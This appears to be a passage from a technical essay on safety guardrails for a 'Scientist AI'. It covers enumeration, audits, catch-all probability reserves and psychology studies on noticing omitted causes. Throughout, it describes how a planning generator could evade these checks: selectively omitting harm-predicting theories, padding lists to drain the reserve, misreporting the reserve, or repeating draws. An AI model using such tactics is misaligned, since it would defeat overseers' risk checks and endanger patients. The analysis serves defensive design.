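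The faster methods cannot certify that they have found every good tree. On one dataset, the quick version of *ArborEnum* found 94.5% of the good trees in 219 seconds. With a looser threshold it found all of them in 331 seconds, but only the exact version, which took 27 hours, could show that none were missing. A quick check is still useful against accidental omissions, since there is no reason to expect them to coincide with the trees it misses. It is less reliable against a generator that can predict which trees the check will miss.

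Branch and bound can also answer a guardrail's question without listing the theories. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) describes a program that searches for near-optimal trees under which a proposed decision would miss its target. A guardrail could similarly search for any theory that scores above the bar and gives a harm probability above 5%. If it found one, that theory would matter to the decision. Proving that none exists would answer the guardrail's question, but would not account for the combined effect of many theories that score below the bar.

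### Testing a generator where the full answer is known

When a question has too many theories to enumerate, developers can still test the generator on smaller questions. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu and colleagues (2022) trained a GFlowNet, the kind of network proposed for Scientist AI's generator, to sample causal diagrams. On small diagrams, its output was close to the exact posterior.

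*Generative Flow Networks* (2025) describes such a test with five variables. The experimenters pick a random causal diagram and simulate data from it. A program then calculates the exact posterior probability of each of the 29,281 possible diagrams, and the experimenters compare these probabilities with the network's approximation. If the network almost never produces a diagram with a high posterior probability, the comparison shows the omission and its size.

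Good results on problems with five variables are weaker evidence about problems with twenty, where there are far more diagrams to miss. The test also catches search failures and learned biases better than it catches omissions that serve a goal. A generator that can plan might detect which problems are small enough for developers to check completely, and omit theories only in the larger ones.

### Random audits

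An auditor can use less computation than full enumeration requires by drawing theories at random from the grammar, scoring them, and checking whether any good ones are missing from the generator's list. If a fraction p of all theories are good but missing, the chance of finding none in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An auditor who draws 3,000 theories and finds no omission can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the theories in the grammar are good ones missing from the list.

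We can infer little about the answer from this. Of the 35 billion formulas with ten operations, 0.1% is 35 million. More importantly, the audit counts all theories equally, while the answer weights them by posterior probability. A single missing formula would be less than one ten-billionth of the list but could hold 20% of the posterior.

Good theories are usually far too rare for random draws to find. Heile and colleagues cite an estimate that even a generous set of near-optimal decision trees makes up about 10⁻³⁷ percent of all possible trees. At that rate, a billion random draws would have about a 10⁻³⁰ chance of finding one. An audit that relied on random draws would almost certainly find no omissions, even if the generator had left out every good theory.

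If the auditor could draw theories in proportion to their posterior, the same arithmetic would bound the missing share of the posterior. Finding no omissions in 82 draws would put that share below 3.7%, which is enough to settle the firmware case. But drawing theories this way is the generator's job, and an auditor who could do it reliably would have little need for the generator. The Monk2 results show that a posterior sampler may reach only a small part of a set of good theories.

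Random sampling is more useful for choosing which questions to audit than for choosing which theories to check. Developers could pick 300 questions at random from those with few enough possible theories to enumerate, then compare the generator's list for each with the complete list. If no list left out a serious theory, they could be 95% confident that the generator omits one in at most about 1% of such questions. The result wouldn't apply to questions with too many theories to enumerate, and a generator that omitted theories only in rare, high-stakes cases could still pass.

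### Duplicates and scoring errors

Merging theories that mean the same thing is easy for formulas with only addition and multiplication, because a program can multiply out the brackets and compare the results. For richer languages, it is impossible in general. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can always tell whether two formulas are equal if they may combine functions such as sines, exponentials and absolute values. Nor can any algorithm always tell whether two theories written as computer programs give the same output for every input.

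In practice, programs merge the duplicates they can recognize. Bartlett and colleagues used algebra software and a set of rewriting rules, and accepted that some duplicates would remain, which for them only meant extra fitting. In a check for omissions, a leftover duplicate can cause a false alarm, because the program reports a theory as missing when the generator has listed it in another form. Duplicates can also distort the posterior, because a theory then counts once for each way of writing it.

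Merging too much is more dangerous. A programmer might treat two theories as the same if they make the same predictions for all the available data. In the firmware case, that would merge the theory that the alarm always works with the theory that it fails on a low battery, since no log covers a pump with both the new firmware and a low battery. The report would then no longer show the omission. The program should therefore also compare what the theories predict for the action under review.

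Scoring can also hide a theory. A formula with adjustable constants gets a fair score only if the program finds good values for them, and fitting programs sometimes settle on poor ones. Bartlett and colleagues fitted each formula up to 30 times from different random starting points. For the best 100 formulas on the galaxy data, 1.7% of attempts ended far from the best fit. Repeating the fit makes such errors unlikely to matter here, but their guarantee still assumes perfect fitting. If every attempt at a good formula failed, the program would give it a poor score and the check would miss it.

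Complex theories can also take a long time to score. If testing each theory required running a hospital ward simulation that took one second, scoring all 35 billion ten-operation formulas would take about 1,100 years on one processor. A neural estimator might be faster, but its mistakes would become mistakes in the certificate.

### Theories in plain language

Theories in plain language are the hardest to enumerate. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words. Most are nonsense, many of the rest are paraphrases of one another, and no finite set of rules picks out exactly the sensible theories.

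*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini et al., 2026) calls exhaustive enumeration infeasible for hypotheses of this kind. In the paper's system, one language model proposes hypotheses, such as that longer counterarguments are more persuasive, and another tests them on data. The system found that people are more persuasive when they widen the range of choices others see. It proposed this only after finding that making concessions and presenting a problem as a matter of degree both help. A grammar written before the research began could easily have lacked a term for widening choices. The results show that sampling can find useful hypotheses, but not how many it misses.

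A practical compromise is to enumerate only the part of a question where an omission would be most dangerous. Engineers could write a template such as "the update causes [effect] in [part] when [condition]". With 12 effects, 30 parts and 25 conditions, the template produces 9,000 sentences that anyone can read. An estimator that scored each one in a tenth of a second would finish in 15 minutes. Allowing two faults at once would raise the number to about 40 million, so the engineers would have to choose which pairs to include. Language models could help write the template, since they are better at stating a rule than at listing everything it covers.

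This would suit LawZero's mid-2026 design, in which the Predictor may overlook a danger until a statement mentions it. A program could give the Predictor all 9,000 statements, whether or not the Explainer had generated them. These would include the statement about the alarm and a low battery, which would raise the estimated risk from 1.4% to 13.1%. The drawback is more false alarms. If the Predictor badly overestimated the danger for one statement in a thousand, each update would produce about nine false warnings, and someone would have to investigate them before the hospital could install the update.

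## The case for reserving probability for unlisted theories

Enumeration can find missing theories only when the theories' format has a grammar small enough to search. For theories in plain language, a more modest precaution is to assume the list may be incomplete and reserve some probability for the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true.

When the alarm theory is missing from the firmware list, the two remaining theories share all the probability. A catch-all would reserve some of it for unlisted theories, so the guardrail would have to account for the possibility that one of them predicts harm.

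### From one estimate to an interval

Suppose the developers set the reserve at 0.2. The documented theory then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 and the restart theory 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, as in the full calculation. Together they contribute 0.011 to the estimate. The catch-all contributes 0.2 times the average probability of harm under the unlisted theories. That average is unknown but must lie between 0 and 1, so the estimate lies between 0.011 and 0.211. The correct answer, 0.131, is inside this interval. A guardrail that permits an action only if the whole interval is below 5% now blocks the update.

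If r is the probability reserved for unlisted theories and L is the average harm probability among the listed theories, the interval runs from (1 − r) × L to (1 − r) × L + r. The table gives the results for the two-theory list.

| Reserve | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Average harm under unlisted theories at which the estimate reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.024 | – |
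| 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.063 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.011 | 0.211 | 0.195 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.507 | 0.086 |

The highest estimate is always at least as large as the reserve, so with a 5% threshold, a reserve of 5% or more blocks every action, even one that is perfectly safe according to every listed theory. With a 20% reserve, the guardrail would block a change to the pump's screen brightness just as it would block new firmware.

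Blocking everything also harms people. Suppose the old firmware has a known fault with a 4% chance of harming a patient, and the update fixes it. Blocking the update leaves that risk in place to avoid a danger that nobody has described. An unlisted theory might also predict that keeping the old firmware is worse than anyone thinks. If the guardrail applied the same reserve to both options, it would reject both and give the hospital no guidance.

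Developers could avoid this by assuming a probability of harm under the unlisted theories. If 2% of past updates had caused harm that nobody predicted, the estimate would be 0.011 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.015, and the update would pass. That assumption is reasonable if the generator omits theories by accident. But if it omits them because they predict harm, the probability of harm under the unlisted theories is much higher than average, and in this case it is 0.60.

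### The missing likelihood

The idea of a catch-all goes back at least to a 1962 discussion among statisticians, which a statistics blog reprinted as Barnard (2015), *The “catch-all” factor*. In it, Leonard Savage suggested completing any list of hypotheses with "something else". He admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" would be vague, but he thought "something else" itself usually had a very small probability.

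The philosopher Abner Shimony gave the catch-all a larger role in his 1970 essay *Scientific Inference*. According to Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Shimony reasoned that science is difficult and that scientists have often had to choose among theories before anyone had thought of the right one. The theories already proposed should therefore start with fairly low probabilities, and the catch-all with a fairly high one. But according to *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016), Shimony did not want to assign the catch-all a numerical probability.

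The main difficulty with reserving probability for unlisted theories is that a hypothesis that says only that the others are false makes no predictions of its own. George Barnard raised this with Savage in 1962 by asking for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", a question that has no answer.

Without that likelihood, Bayes' rule cannot update the reserve. Let τ be the catch-all's prior, x the probability it gives the data, and m the average probability that the listed theories give the data. The catch-all's posterior is then

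τx ÷ [τx + (1 − τ)m]

In the trial-ward example, both listed theories gave the silent alarm a probability of 0.001. If the catch-all has a prior of 0.2 and gives the silent alarm a probability of x, its posterior after this single observation ranges from 0 when x is 0 to 0.996 when x is 1.

Even a tiny reserve can become important. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, imagine an urn of 10¹⁵ balls and 26 theories about its contents. Theory A, with a probability of about one half, is that every ball is labelled A except for one labelled Z. Theory B is half as probable and is the same but with B as the common label, and so on up to theory Y. Theory Z, with a probability of about one in 67 million, is that all the balls are labelled Z. Somebody draws a ball labelled Z. A reasoner who has ignored theory Z as too improbable still gives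 theory A a probability of one half. With theory Z included, the probability of theory A falls to about one in 30 million.

Fitelson and Thomason conclude that ignoring improbable or unknown theories is safe only if no unknown theory could explain the data, or if at least one known theory gives the data a reasonably high probability. The formula for the catch-all's posterior shows why. A reserve of 1% can rise to at most 2% if the listed theories give the data an average probability of 0.5, but to as much as 91% if they give it 0.001.

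Reserving probability for unlisted theories helps somewhat with anomalies, since a guardrail could widen its interval whenever every listed theory fits badly. But poor fit is harder to test for in long records, because any exact sequence of ten thousand log entries is improbable even under the true theory. And before anyone installs the update, there is no anomaly to justify raising the reserve, so the answer depends on the reserve the developers initially set.

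### Comparing only the listed theories

Salmon thought the catch-all's likelihood was hopeless to estimate, because doing so would mean guessing the future history of science. He proposed to avoid it by comparing theories in pairs:

P(T₁ | data) ÷ P(T₂ | data) = [P(T₁) ÷ P(T₂)] × [P(data | T₁) ÷ P(data | T₂)]

The catch-all affects both posteriors through the same denominator, so it doesn't change their ratio. In the firmware case, the documented theory is ahead of the restart theory by five to three whether the reserve is 0, 0.2 or 0.9.

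This is enough for a scientist who has to decide which of two theories to work on. Salmon accepted that it doesn't evaluate either theory alone, and his own example from nineteenth-century optics shows how much that can matter. The wave theory of light explained more than the particle theory, but neither could explain why some gases absorb very narrow bands of sunlight and let through the colours on either side. The physicist David Brewster pressed this objection against the wave theory in 1831. Salmon writes that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong, because the explanation came only with the overthrow of classical physics. Comparing the two theories would have favoured the wave theory without revealing how strong the catch-all was.

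A guardrail needs the probability of harm, and a ratio of five to three between two theories is compatible with almost any probability of harm. In the 1962 discussion, the statistician Dennis Lindley took a different view from Salmon's. He was content to report probabilities conditional on one of the suggested hypotheses being true, and to add new hypotheses when somebody thought of them. His colleague Egon Pearson teased him that people start out knowing their probabilities are conditional, and "when you come to the answer you forget about it". A guardrail makes the same mistake when it compares 1.4%, the risk if one of the two listed theories is true, with a 5% threshold meant for the overall risk.

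Barnard added that probabilities conditional on different lists are not comparable. This is a problem for a guardrail that applies one threshold to every action. The list for one action might cover 99% of the full posterior and the list for another only half, yet the guardrail would pass a reported risk of 1.4% in both cases.

The condition can also be implicit in the question. Savage's example was "What is the melting point of californium?" The question assumes that the metal melts, although it might turn straight into gas or soften gradually like glass. Measurements can produce a neat range of melting points without testing that assumption.

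### Drawing new theories from the reserve

A catch-all also reserves probability for new theories, so that they need not start at zero. This matters because no evidence could raise a probability of zero. In 1992, the philosopher John Earman described the catch-all as a well of probability for theories not yet born. When somebody proposes a new theory, it takes its probability from the catch-all, and the theories already listed keep theirs.

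Earman worried that this arrangement would leave less and less probability for later theories. If the reserved probability starts at 0.2 and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth gets about 0.0002. He also doubted that the arrangement could describe scientific revolutions, in which new theories change what people think is possible.

Wenmackers and Romeijn turned the idea into a set of rules called open-minded Bayesianism, which has a "vocal" and a "silent" version. The vocal version writes the catch-all's prior and likelihood into every equation as symbols with no numerical value. The posteriors then contain unknowns, but the ratios between the listed theories' posteriors do not. The silent version leaves out the catch-all and treats every probability as conditional on the current list. When adding a new theory, the reasoner gives it a posterior of p and multiplies all the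 others by 1 − p.

They recommend a hybrid in which the reasoner says nothing about the catch-all, the probability reserved for unlisted theories, until somebody proposes a new theory. The reasoner then gives the new theory a prior taken from the catch-all, works out how well it fits the data already collected, and rescales the other probabilities. In every version, the probabilities of the old theories keep the same ratios to one another.

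Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She thinks each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a clean kitchen and 20% in a dirty one. All five test positive. If she started with equal priors, she should be almost certain that the kitchen is dirty, since this result is about three million times as probable there. But even in a dirty kitchen, the probability of five positives is only 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. So she considers a third theory, that her test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. With equal priors for all three, the new theory ends up 3,125 times as probable as the dirty kitchen, without her testing another dish.

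In the pump example, the silent rule corrects the omission exactly once somebody names the missing theory. If an engineer thinks of the alarm theory and gives it a posterior of 0.2, the posteriors of the other two theories fall from 0.625 and 0.375 to 0.5 and 0.3, and the estimate returns to 13.1%. Until somebody names the theory, the estimate stays at 1.4%. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that people can use their framework to decide what to believe only while they suppose that the true theory is on the list.

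Earman worried that the probability reserved for unlisted theories, the catch-all, would shrink as new theories drew on it. One answer is never to give the catch-all a definite value, so that it cannot run low. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, object that a reserve with no definite value places no limit on how much probability new theories can take. More basically, a guardrail needs a number because it has to compare the reserve with a threshold such as 5%.

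Sterkenburg and de Heide also prove that the rules can stop a reasoner from ever settling on the truth. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time and the true theory is already on the list. Occasionally somebody adds a false theory that predicts tails with certainty on the next toss, and the reasoner gives it a posterior a little above 10%. The reasoner's predicted chance of tails keeps jumping above the true 10%, however long this goes on. Requiring the reasoner to set a prior first helps little, because a theory written after the data can fit them perfectly. After ten tosses, such a theory can typically reach a posterior of 10% from a prior of about one in 200.

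Their remedy limits the priors of new theories and gives them no credit for fitting earlier data, by treating each one as having predicted that data exactly as well as the existing list did. This stops the false theories, but it would also stop the food inspector from using her five positive tests as evidence that the strips were contaminated. In the trial ward, an engineer who thought of the alarm theory because of the silent pump could not count that pump as evidence for the theory.

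A generator could exploit either rule, because the reserve shrinks as the list grows. Suppose the reserve starts at 0.2 and the generator proposes nine more theories, all harmless variations on the documented one. Each takes 0.02 from the reserve and gives a 1% probability of harm. That leaves 0.02 in the reserve, so the highest possible estimate is 0.011 + 0.18 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.033. The update passes, and the list looks more thorough.

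In *Vindication*, Shimony held that every seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance. He suggested treating a proposal as serious if it comes from circumstances that have produced good proposals before. Everything a capable generator wrote would meet that test, including padding. A safer rule would give new theories probability only for predictions that differ from those of theories already on the list, and would let a neutral component decide how much.

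### Setting the number

The simplest option is a fixed reserve based on past experience. If engineers investigated 200 pump faults and their first list missed the real cause for eight, the reserve would be 8 ÷ 200 = 0.04. The highest estimate for the update would then be 0.96 × 0.01375 + 0.04 = 0.053, just enough to block it. Asking experts for a number instead is risky, since people tend to underestimate the probability of "all other causes".

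A fixed reserve assumes that the current list is as likely to be incomplete as the earlier ones. A generator that selects which theories to show can break this assumption without changing the average omission rate. If it leaves out the true theory in 4% of cases, and those are the cases where the truth is alarming, a 4% reserve is right on average but far too small in those cases.

The guardrail needs the unlisted theories' share of the posterior, and somebody would have to score those theories to calculate it. Scientist AI's preference for short theories gives only their share of the prior, which is what remains after subtracting the listed theories' priors. If the two listed theories each take 20 bits to write, their priors add up to about two in a million, and nearly all the rest belongs to theories that fit the data terribly.

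A second approach estimates the reserve from how often new theories are still turning up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. If n draws from a generator produce N₁ theories that appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw will be new is

N₁ ÷ n

Suppose 20 draws produce the documented theory eleven times, the restart theory five times and four other theories once each. The estimate is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2.

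This works because each theory contributes almost the same amount, on average, to N₁ ÷ n as to the probability that the next draw is new. If the generator produces a theory with probability p on each draw, the chance that the theory is still unseen after n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, so it contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ on average to the probability of a new theory. Its average contribution to N₁ ÷ n is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. But p equals the theory's posterior only if the generator samples faithfully. If the generator never produces the alarm theory, p is zero and the theory contributes nothing to either figure. If a generator produced the documented theory thirteen times, the restart theory seven times and nothing else, the estimated reserve would be zero.

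The Dirichlet process, a statistical model for data with an unknown number of categories, gives a different rule. The chance that the next draw is new after n draws is

α ÷ (n + α)

where α is a positive number that is larger when people expect more variety. With α = 5 and 20 draws, the reserve is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2. The rule assumes that the chance of something new depends only on how many draws there have been. A generator that controls the number of draws can therefore shrink the reserve by repeating itself. With α = 5, it takes 132 draws to bring the reserve below the 3.7% at which the firmware update is certain to pass, even if all 132 produce the same two theories.

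Developers can also fit α to the sample. Under the model, the expected number of distinct theories in n draws is α/α + α/(α + 1) + … + α/(α + n − 1), so six distinct theories in 20 draws suggest an α of about 2.5. The reserve then depends on what the generator produces, so the generator can influence it.

| Result of 20 draws | Good–Turing | Dirichlet process, α fixed at 5 | Dirichlet process, α fitted |
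|---|---|---|---|
| Two common theories and four that appear once | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| The two common theories only | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

In the second row, both methods that learn from the sample produce a reserve small enough to allow the update. The fixed α avoids this as long as someone other than the generator also sets the number of draws, but it then gives every question the same reserve, whatever the list contains. Comparing two generators' lists gives another estimate, which depends on how independently the generators work.

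### Who reports the reserve

If the generator reports the reserve, it gains a second way to influence the answer. In the firmware case, it could leave out the alarm theory and report a reserve of 0.03. The highest estimate would then be 0.043, and the update would pass. It could also report a reserve of 0.3 to stop a harmless action. A reserve is harder for a reader to challenge than a theory because it is only a number, with no content that an engineer can test.

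Having the estimator report the number would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. LawZero's Predictor, for example, could assign a probability to the statement "none of these theories is true". But a Predictor that accounts for the alarm only when a statement mentions it will probably also overestimate the probability that the list is complete.

A scoring rule can reward whichever component reports the reserve for getting it right. One common rule, the Brier score, charges a penalty of (1 − r)² if the true theory turns out to be missing from the list and r² if it is there. If the true theory is missing with probability q, the average penalty is

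q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The average penalty is smallest when r equals q, so the best strategy is to report the honest probability. With q = 0.2, the average penalty is 0.16 for an honest report and about 0.19 for a report of 0.03.

To apply the rule, somebody has to find out whether the true theory was on the list. The hospital may never learn what the update would have done if the guardrail blocks it, and even if the guardrail permits it, the alarm may go untested until a battery runs low. Training on such outcomes would also give the system information about the effects of its answers, which LawZero's consequence invariance forbids. Developers would need questions whose answers are already settled and don't depend on what the system reports.

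The penalty is also too weak to deter a generator that gains from omitting theories on only a few questions. Suppose it answers 999 questions honestly, then leaves out the true theory on one and reports a reserve of 0.03. Its penalty on that question is 0.97², or about 0.94, which adds less than 0.001 to its average over all thousand questions. A larger penalty for high-stakes questions would help, if developers could identify those questions beforehand and score enough of them.

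### Tests with the true theory removed

Developers can test the estimator using cases with a known explanation. They delete that explanation from some lists, leave other lists intact, and check whether the reported reserve is higher when the correct explanation is missing. This lets them test the estimator before any real omission is discovered.

The results depend on how often the developers delete the true theory. If the remaining theories fit the data well, the estimator may be unable to tell a shortened list from a complete one, and can then only report the overall rate of deletion. If the tests delete the true theory half the time, the estimator would learn a reserve of 0.5 for such lists and block every action. At a deletion rate of 1%, it would learn a reserve of 0.01 and allow the firmware update. Neither rate measures how often a real generator omits the true theory. Random deletions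 also differ from those of a generator that removes only the theories that would change the decision.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a simple test of this kind. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this was now the right choice, which left 68 usable questions. Six language models answered both versions, with instructions to reason step by step.

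All six models did worse on the modified questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell least, from 63 correct answers to 57. OpenAI's o3-mini, the other reasoning model, fell from 65 to 54. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell most, from 55 to 29, so it chose a wrong medical option on more than half of the questions. The remaining three models lost between 18 and 25 correct answers each. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The direction of the error still matters, because a model that settles for the best remaining option will also give too little probability to a catch-all.

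The test can't distinguish a model that recognizes when the right answer is missing from one that is merely willing to reject the list, and this matters for setting a reserve. "None of the other answers" was correct on every modified question and absent from the original questions, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100% on the modified ones. The test would also need to offer that option on questions where a listed answer is right. GPT-5.1 often made this kind of error when it reviewed correct answer keys, flagging them as wrong.

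The medical questions were also easier in one respect than the firmware case, because a model that knew the correct treatment could notice that it was missing from the options. Someone judging whether two theories about a new update are enough has no such answer to look for. Even a perfect score on the medical test would therefore not show that a model can set the reserve when it has never considered the missing theory.

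## What human readers can realistically check

The language models that picked a wrong medical option over "None of the other answers" made a mistake that psychologists had already found in people. Experiments since the 1970s have tested whether people notice when a list of causes is incomplete and whether seeing how a model works helps them catch its errors.

### The car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein removed branches from one to see whether readers would notice. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later review, gives the main figures.

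College students looked at a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how many of every 100 failures to start each reason would cause. The full diagram had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus one for "All Other Problems". Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the six named branches missing. Everyone read in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities.

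Students with the full diagram attributed a combined 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. Students whose diagram lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "other", but they attributed 14%.

| Readers and missing branches | "Other", full diagram | "Other", shortened diagram | Result of rescaling alone | Result of full adjustment |
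|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 16.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 9.7% | 44.1% |

The "rescaling" column shows the result of deleting the missing branches and scaling up the others to total 100%, as Bayes' rule does with a shortened list of theories. The first group of students came very close to these figures, and their average for the battery, 43.2%, matched exactly. Readers who rescale as a guardrail does would be a poor check on it, because they would make the same error.

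The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. But their experience may have helped, since they moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for students with the same shortened diagram. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people. In a later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also more accurate and less biased by the omissions, though they still didn't adjust fully.

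A reader who only partly adjusts for a missing theory sometimes adjusts enough to block an update. Suppose a hospital asks a reader to set the catch-all's probability for the two-theory firmware list, which lacks a theory with a posterior of 0.2. A reader who moves 16% of that 0.2 to the catch-all sets it at about 0.03. The highest possible estimate of harm is then 4.5%, and the firmware update passes. A reader who moves 41% sets the catch-all at about 0.08, which raises the highest possible estimate to 9.4% and blocks the update.

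A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a diagram with a shortened list of causes thought the car was less likely to fail overall. This finding is closer to the guardrail case, because a guardrail relies on the total probability of harm.

### Why the missing causes disappear

Researchers have disagreed about what the fault-tree result means. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations. The first is availability, where people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and often don't think of causes that aren't on the page. The second is ambiguity, where the branches have no sharp boundaries, so a student may think of a corroded cable and count it under "battery". The third is credibility, where people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the important causes.

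Students had some reason for that trust, because the original instructions described the branches on the page as "major deficiencies", and they could reasonably infer that anything left out was minor. This excuse is weaker for the mechanics, since those who saw the full diagram attributed a quarter of all failures to the ignition system alone.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the problem is availability, readers need help thinking of causes. If it is ambiguity, a strict format with sharply defined theories should help, which supports the case for the readable formats that LawZero wants. If it is credibility, a well-written list from a capable generator could make the problem worse by giving readers more reason to trust it.

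The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around the effect of descriptions in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some support, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

support(A) ÷ [support(A) + support(B)]

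Breaking a broad description into specific parts usually increases its total support, even though the event is the same. Suppose a reader of the firmware list gives a support of 5 to the theory that the update works as documented, 3 to the restart theory and 0.5 to "something else". The judged probability of "something else" is 0.5 ÷ 8.5, or about 6%. If the list replaces "something else" with "it silences the alarm on a low battery", "it changes the flow rate" and "any other fault", the reader might give these supports of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The total for unlisted theories then rises to 2, and their judged probability to 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, although the reader has learned nothing new about the pump.

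A generator could use this effect in reverse. It could split the documented theory into separate entries for wards, operating theatres and ambulances, each clear and relevant. If this raised the theory's total support from 5 to 7, the judged probability of "something else" would fall below 5%.

*Support Theory* reports that the effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities, so asking "in how many of 100 hospitals?" may help a little. It can't fully remove the effect, because the fault-tree participants were already told to estimate frequencies.

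### How many theories people think of

Readers might still catch omissions by writing their own lists. From 1977 to 1980, psychologists at the University of Oklahoma studied how well people do this. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) summarizes the results of 14 experiments.

One of these was a doctoral project, Mehle's *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*. Mechanics from the university's motor pool and students who knew something about cars read descriptions of a faulty car and thought aloud about possible causes. The mechanics named 3.36 causes per problem on average and the students 3.43. When Mehle pooled everyone's answers and discarded the illogical ones, 17.8 causes per problem remained, so a typical person had named about a fifth of them. The pool may have included some far-fetched causes, and the mechanics may have named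 better causes than the students, which the study couldn't measure.

The participants also estimated how likely it was that their lists contained the true cause. If all of those estimates had been right, the probabilities of the causes in the pooled list would have added up to about 5, but they cannot add up to more than 1.

In another task, participants saw some of the courses a student had taken and listed subjects the student might be majoring in. This allowed a more exact comparison, because the researchers could calculate each subject's probability from 166,858 enrolment records. In one study, students' lists had a 48% chance of containing the right subject, and professional curriculum advisers' lists had a 51% chance. Listing every subject with a probability above 2% would have raised the chance to 89%.

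People again overestimated how complete their lists were. They overestimated less when the researchers asked them to think of further possibilities or showed them some, which supports the availability explanation. People who had written their own lists were more overconfident than people who judged a list someone else had supplied. An engineer who writes a list of pump faults and finds all of them on the generator's list may therefore feel surer that the generator's list is complete than the comparison justifies.

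The way people search for hypotheses also makes some omissions especially likely. In an earlier study that Gettys and colleagues describe, people mostly looked for new hypotheses when the data contradicted the ones they had, and added one only if it was a close competitor to the best so far. These habits suit a mechanic looking for the most likely fault, but not someone checking a guardrail. In the firmware case, nothing yet contradicts the two reassuring theories, and an alarm theory could push the estimate past the threshold even if it were too improbable to be a close competitor.

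People are better at judging a hypothesis than at thinking of one. Each extra piece of evidence added 1.8 seconds to participants' time when they had to come up with a hypothesis, and 0.7 seconds when they only had to check one that others had generated. Chen and colleagues found the same gap between listing and judging in language models.

### Readers of transparent models

A readable format might also help by showing readers how a theory reaches its prediction, so that they can see when the prediction is likely to be wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model, which added up fixed amounts such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw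 these amounts, and others saw only the price the model predicted. The model used either two features or eight, but every version gave the same prices for the main test apartments.

One test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it left out the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Everyone could see the number of bedrooms on the screen.

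Participants who saw the model's workings corrected this mistake less than those who didn't. In the first experiment, with 998 people using a model, the test statistics imply a small difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. In a repeat with 598 people and lower prices, the difference was about a third of a standard deviation. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

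People who saw the transparent two-feature model were best at predicting what price it would give, but understanding the model better didn't help them notice what it left out. The benefit of transparency also depended on the model having few features. People who saw the workings of the eight-feature model were worse at predicting its prices than people who saw no workings.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a red message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Transparency again made corrections smaller, by a little over a third of a standard deviation, when participants didn't see the message. When they did, transparency made no significant difference, and their estimates improved overall.

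A guardrail could issue a similar warning without knowing which theory was missing. In the firmware case, a program could search the logs for every combination of conditions the update might face and report that no log covers the new firmware on a low battery. This would show the engineer where to look, provided the logs record battery levels.

These experiments are limited evidence about Scientist AI because the participants were not property experts, they all used one kind of model, and the task concerned apartment prices rather than causal theories. An engineer may also study a safety case far more carefully than someone earning $2.50 for an online task. But the results count against assuming that a reader who can follow a theory will also notice what it omits.

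### When the AI writes the first list

Engineers who assess hazards already use language models to draft lists of what could go wrong. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that reviewing such a draft narrows what the engineer considers. The draft sets the categories, and checking its entries takes time that the engineer could have spent looking for other hazards. An engineer who thinks of a hazard missing from the draft may doubt it and drop it, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule.

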